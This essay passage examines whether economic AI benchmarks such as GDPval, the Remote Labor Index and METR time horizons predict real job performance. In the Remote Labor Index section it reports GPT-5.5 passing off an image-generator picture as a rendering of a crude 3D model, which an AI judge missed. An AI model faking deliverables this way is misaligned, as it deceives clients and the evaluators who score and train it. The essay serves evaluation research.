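These jobs suit models unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two. They also avoid much of the usual review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than six months to read 535,000 lines, so the supervising engineer must have relied mainly on automatic checks. Most changes to a product, by contrast, require somebody to decide whether the new behaviour is what customers want.

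### A missing skill or a queue somewhere else

Benchmark gains may shrink in shipped products because the model writes code that passes tests but that maintainers don't want, as often happened in METR's study. A benchmark that gives such code full marks is measuring the wrong thing, and training on it could raise the score without fixing the problem.

But the gain may also shrink because other steps limit how quickly a firm can release software. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time between a request and a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while producing perfect code. The whole process then takes 77% as long as before (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), so the firm can release 30% more software. The 2.8 and the 30% match what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. The 36% is invented, so the example doesn't show that this is what happened, but it does show that their result could occur without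 poor code.

Review is an obvious place for work to pile up, as the title of He and colleagues' paper suggests. If a team can review 100 changes a week and its developers begin to submit 200, either the backlog grows by 100 a week or each change gets half as much attention. Hiring more excellent programmers would cause the same problem, so a review backlog doesn't by itself show that benchmark scores overstate a model's coding ability.

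The two explanations overlap because code quality affects review time. A reviewer can approve a short patch that follows the project's conventions in a few minutes, but may need an hour for a sprawling one that is equally correct. Some of the apparent shortage of reviewers is therefore due to a weakness in the models. FrontierCode could detect part of this weakness because its criteria cover scope and readability, but SWE-bench would not.

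A firm could test whether its coding model or its review capacity is limiting releases by randomly giving some teams a model that writes more mergeable code, and others an extra reviewer but the old model. If releases rose only in the first group, the model was the constraint. If they rose only in the second, review was the constraint, and a better coding score would have made little difference to that firm, even if it reflected real improvement. If they rose in neither, the delay is probably elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what to build.

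## Benchmarks argued to carry over to practical work

Software teams can check a benchmark against merged patches and release records, but accounting firms and design studios have little comparable evidence. Their managers usually have to rely on someone's argument that a particular benchmark is close enough to the firm's work to be a guide.

Most of these arguments are that the tasks resemble the job, which is a separate matter from whether scores predict results on the job. A typing test looks little like a secretary's day, but it may still help an employer predict who will get the letters typed. A realistic role-play may be useless for choosing between applicants who have all rehearsed it. Showing that a benchmark predicts work requires comparing models' scores with what the same models achieved for an employer, preferably using models released after developers began to train for the test.

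### Why people expect some tests to transfer

Advocates like tests built from work that someone paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their projects from freelancers who had already done them, along with the brief, the input files and the finished product. This largely avoids Cai's objection to exercises that experts write on request.

They also prefer whole deliverables to questions about the work, since a model that can name the right depreciation rule may still produce a spreadsheet with wrong totals, and they want people to judge the result as a client would. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

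Varied tasks limit how much a developer can gain from skills specific to a benchmark's design. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 categories of freelance work. If the categories were equal in size, a trick that worked in only one of them could add at most about four percentage points to the score.

Advocates' last argument is that users notice the gains. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, said projects his team had pushed along for weeks with other models were finished and approved within days with Fable 5.2. Anthropic chose the testimonial for its launch, so it can't show what a typical customer found. Franzen suggests that teams measure how long a change takes to pass review and how often someone has to redirect the model. Those figures would be evidence that benchmark scores predict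 performance in practical work, while everything else advocates cite only gives reason to hope that they do.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital.

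Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and about five people reviewed each one before OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

Each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts from the occupation compared each attempt blind with the professional's version. Grading one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons at more than an hour each, or about a year of one expert's working time.

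Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Arora (2025) states in *GDPVAL* that OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 by December 2025.

#### Clark's case

In issue 429 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark suggested that GDPval might become for the broad economy what SWE-bench is for coding. He pointed to its range of occupations, the reference files that come with its tasks, and the mix of documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets that models must produce. He called such benchmarks "ecologically valid", a term from psychology for tests whose conditions resemble the setting researchers want to know about. He thought the scores indicated that models were close to fitting into 44 niches of the economy. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model ranked first on GDPval,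 although a rival company created the benchmark.

The comparison with SWE-bench both supports and weakens the case for GDPval, since SWE-bench also became a template for training tasks. GDPval is starting to be used the same way, as Snorkel AI and Surge AI both sell tasks modelled on it.

Clark also quoted OpenAI's finding that models can complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. An employer would gain much less than that, because an expert still has to check the work. If a model drafts a seven-hour task in 0.07 hours and an expert spends an hour checking it, the total is about 1.07 hours, which is 6.5 times as fast as the expert working alone, even if the draft is perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert reviews the draft, tries the model again if the draft is poor, and does the job alone if that fails.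 They still found potential savings for OpenAI's models.

#### What the prompt gives away

One of GDPval's public tasks, which Arora works through, asks an auditor to choose a sample of figures to check in a bank's reports on financial crime. The prompt specifies the confidence level and the tolerable error rate. It also names five parts of the bank with past problems, two measures that carry extra risk, and three countries to include. Applying these rules correctly to a long spreadsheet is real audit work. But much of what clients pay an experienced auditor for is knowing which parts of the bank to distrust, and the prompt already provides that information.

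Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the context of a task takes effort in real life. Models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context from the prompts. They also excluded tasks from GDPval that depend on tacit knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. They planned later versions with more interaction and less tidy instructions. GDPx and AA-Briefcase have since gone further in that direction.

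#### What graders reward

GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting. OpenAI's team gave it a general instruction to check its work, which included turning each file into an image and looking at it. The model then inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often.

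Employers also don't want black squares in their reports, so the five-point gain is a real improvement. But it is weak evidence that the model's analysis is sound, and a developer could achieve it by training on almost any task that produces a PDF. Opus 4.1 had excelled in layout and GPT-5 in accuracy. A firm that can easily fix a layout but can't easily find a wrong number might sensibly have chosen GPT-5, even though it came second.

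Expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. To see what this implies, ignore ties and suppose that each expert picks the better deliverable with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and by the same reasoning it would pick the better deliverable about 75% of the time. A five-point gap in agreement could therefore hide a gap of seven or eight points in accuracy.

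Graders' careless mistakes mostly cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference they all share does not. If they all give polished slides slightly more credit than a client would, more comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely. Blinding helped only partly, because the models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

#### GDPval-AA

Most current GDPval comparisons come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, in which an automated judge compares pairs of deliverables instead of the experts doing so. Models can browse the web and run commands. On the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of these four is uncertain.

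The scale puts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5, which is 266 points higher, would win about 82% of comparisons with it. That is useful for choosing between the two, but it omits the comparison with a professional that made the original GDPval interesting. A model with that lead could still produce work that an audit firm would reject.

Mowshowitz noticed that Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the more expensive Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase's Elo rating, both of which depend on a judge's opinion of the finished work. Franzen reports that Opus led 1,800 to 1,785 on AA-Briefcase, although Fable met more of the written requirements. A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons, so the lead may be due to chance. If it isn't, the judge may be rewarding polish, or Opus may do something valuable that the requirements don't cover.

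### The Remote Labor Index

For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an AI's work with the brief and a freelancer's work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. This is closer to a buying decision than asking which version is better. A project counts as automated only if the AI's version is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers charged a median of $200 per project and an average of $633.

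Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all projects failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Models now pass far more often, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

The best agent at the October 2025 launch automated 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. Fable 5's initial score was 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which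 corresponds to 38 out of 240. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

| Model | Share of projects automated | Equivalent number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | About 50 |
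| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the last figure is about six points either way. Some of the odd rankings lower down can be explained by chance, though. The Decoder points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems, but that score amounts to three projects, compared with six for the best agent at launch.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, argues that the speed of improvement on tests like this one will help show whether AI is gaining economically useful skills faster than workers can find new things they do better than AI. He bets that it is, and asks what will happen to online employment when the score reaches 80%. The benchmark can inform only the AI side of that comparison, because its 240 projects are fixed while clients' requests change.

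#### Human judges and a faked bathroom

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the agent's threshold using older models' projects, 3.3% of which people had accepted. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the agent accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

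An architecture project shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from the 3D model, which was a crude, untextured mass. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the proper software and inspect the shapes. Current models are poor at that, so an AI judge tends to miss the same things as the AI worker.

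The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is somewhat reassuring about leaderboards such as GDPval-AA, which are meant only to rank models. But training a model against such a judge is risky, because the faked picture would have earned a reward.

#### General skill or practice on similar projects

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months could have at least three causes: better models, better conditions for the models, and training on work that resembles the test.

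The models' working conditions improved a great deal between the launch and the mid-2026 update. The Center for AI Safety put each model in a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, gave it up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Running an old model under the new conditions would show how much of the gain came from the conditions, but the published results don't include such a test.

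Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because 230 of the 240 projects are private and nobody can find the briefs by searching. But similar projects would be easy to obtain. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, and collected 550 projects before selecting the final set. At that price, a developer could buy 10,000 for about $410,000, a fraction of the cost of 10,000 purpose-built tasks.

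Such projects would be awkward to use for reinforcement learning because the automated judge accepted too much poor work. A developer could get around this by training the model to imitate the freelancers' finished files. It is unknown whether any developer has done this.

Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the middle of the year, and Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 in November. Because the Fable models already led before the latest jump, a special set of freelance projects for Fable 5.2 is less likely to explain its lead. OpenAI's best score also more than tripled over roughly the same period. The two rival developers could have improved together because of general progress, or because vendors sold both the same kind of material.

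Other tests add something. Mowshowitz compiled Fable 5.2's results on many of them, including these:

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 2.1 (computer-aided design), without tools | 49% | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer), strict scoring | 53% | 55% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66.4% | 67.6% |
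| Harvey's legal benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| ProgramBench | 91.2% | 85.6% |

The large gains are in design and science. A model that had improved equally at everything would not show this pattern, even allowing for tests where scores were already near the maximum. The Remote Labor Index also includes 3D and computer-aided design, so the two results support each other, and Fable 5.2 probably is much better at making objects in software. Mowshowitz thinks the Remote Labor Index result alone is enough to establish that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

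Whether a model learned to redesign rings through general progress or by practising on thousands of them matters little to a jeweller who needs a ring redesigned, but it matters a lot to a law firm. The legal score barely changed. Hong also found that Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard for employees.

Testing the models on kinds of freelance work the benchmark leaves out would separate the explanations fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 categories suitable for their benchmark, but the final set covers only 23. Someone could buy projects from the other 20 and give them to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 under identical conditions. If Fable again passed about twice as many, the gain would extend beyond the kinds of work a developer would have copied. If its lead nearly vanished, practice on similar projects would be the better explanation, though the 20 categories might also need different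 skills.

#### What a client would pay

The benchmark's creators also report how much AI could cut the total cost of the projects. For each project, they count the cheaper of the freelancer's price and the AI's cost if the AI succeeds, and the freelancer's price if it fails. This leaves out the cost of failed AI attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects to give to the AI.

A real client would also pay for the failed attempts. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same spending, each would cost about $360, plus the client's time reviewing rejected work. The rise in success rate from 15.8% to 41.3% might therefore turn a client's loss into a saving, at least on the more expensive projects.

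Freelance market data could show whether the benchmark predicts changes in demand for human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. A much more direct test would compare changes in orders for each category with models' pass rates in that category. For example, if models could do ring designs but not music transcriptions, and clients ordered fewer ring designs from people but as many transcriptions as before, the benchmark would have predicted where demand for human work fell.

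### METR's time horizons

METR converts scores into a unit that anyone can understand: human working time. It has skilled people do each task, records how long they take, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *T*, the model's estimated chance of success is

σ(*b* log₂(*H*/*T*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With *H* at four hours and *b* at 0.7, for example, a model would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. An employer who needs four jobs out of five to succeed should therefore treat this model's horizon as one hour.

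A horizon appeals to employers because it has no maximum score and a longer one looks like progress towards handing over larger jobs. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and programs check most of the answers. To test how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks for messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. That would mean a firm with messy work sees the same progress later. Even METR's messiest tasks were tidier than much office work, so the lag for a real firm could be longer.

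Time horizons don't work for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety plotted each model's pass rate against the time the freelancers had taken and found that it stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A flat line at 16% never reaches 50%, so it gives no time horizon. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly.

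This result applies to a mix of different kinds of work. Within programming, longer tasks are harder for models, so a longer time horizon is informative there. But a horizon of several hours in software does not justify handing over several hours of someone's work in another field.

### Terminals, customers and computer screens

Terminal-Bench tests models at a command line, where people control a computer by typing instructions. The current tasks cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, and a program checks the outcome. Lambert counts it among the benchmarks made up of paid work. Another argument for it is that coding agents use the same kind of interface on customers' computers, so the test conditions are close to actual use.

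The benchmark's maintainers have had to repair it repeatedly. According to Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 corrected the environments and instructions of 2.0 so that their faults would no longer affect scores. Version 4.0 brought harder tasks and new limits on time and computing power, and 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but changes the programs that check them. These repairs reflect well on the maintainers, but they also mean that buyers should not compare scores from different versions. With 66 tasks, each is worth about 1.5 points, so Fable 5.2's lead of 1.2 points over Opus 5.5 on version 4.0 is less than one task.

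Terminal-Bench resembles real work, but Toloka has still modeled training tasks on it. GPT-5.5's high score on Terminal-Bench did not carry over to Agents' Last Exam.

The tau-bench family simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested must follow the company's rules while looking up information and changing records. In the telecom version, the customer must also act, such as by changing a phone setting, so the agent has to instruct the customer as well as take actions itself. The newest version, set in a bank, adds a large, disorganised collection of documents. Artificial Analysis describes the banking cases as realistic workflows, and Zhu counted two tests from the family as economic.

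Unlike GDPval, these tests include a person who replies to the model, but that person is simulated and never loses patience for reasons the designers didn't anticipate. Fixed answer keys are another weakness. Anthropic's guide for engineers describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the benchmark marked it as a failure. An airline might agree with that mark, since it would rather close the loophole than have an agent exploit it, but the score doesn't show whether it would.

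Clark makes a similar case for OSWorld 2.0, in which models do long jobs across several programs, such as processing an insurance claim. He regards it as a proxy for how well AI can do complicated work on computers. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

In its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model's results on the same benchmark as a significant efficiency gain in real knowledge work. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations on the benchmark. In an office, saving about 35 minutes would matter if someone were waiting for the result, but much less if the job ran overnight or if checking the result took an hour.

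### How far the evidence goes

In the table, "none found" means there is no known comparison between a benchmark's scores and results for an employer, and "unknown" means the supply of similar training tasks is unclear. An audit firm could make one of the missing comparisons itself by randomly assigning each staff member one of two models that differ by 20 points on GDPval, then comparing the hours per finished audit.

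| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Judge | Look-alike training data | Direct evidence of transfer to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | Experts in the occupation | On sale from Snorkel AI and Surge AI | None found |
| GDPval-AA | GDPval | Automated judge | Same as GDPval | None found |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly freelancers' past projects | Trained people and specialists | Unknown | None found |
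| METR's time horizons | Mostly software tasks, timed with people | Mostly programs | Coding tasks in general are on sale | None found |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical tasks written for the test | Programs | On sale from Toloka | None found |
| Tau-bench family | Invented customer-service cases | Mostly programs | Unknown | None found |
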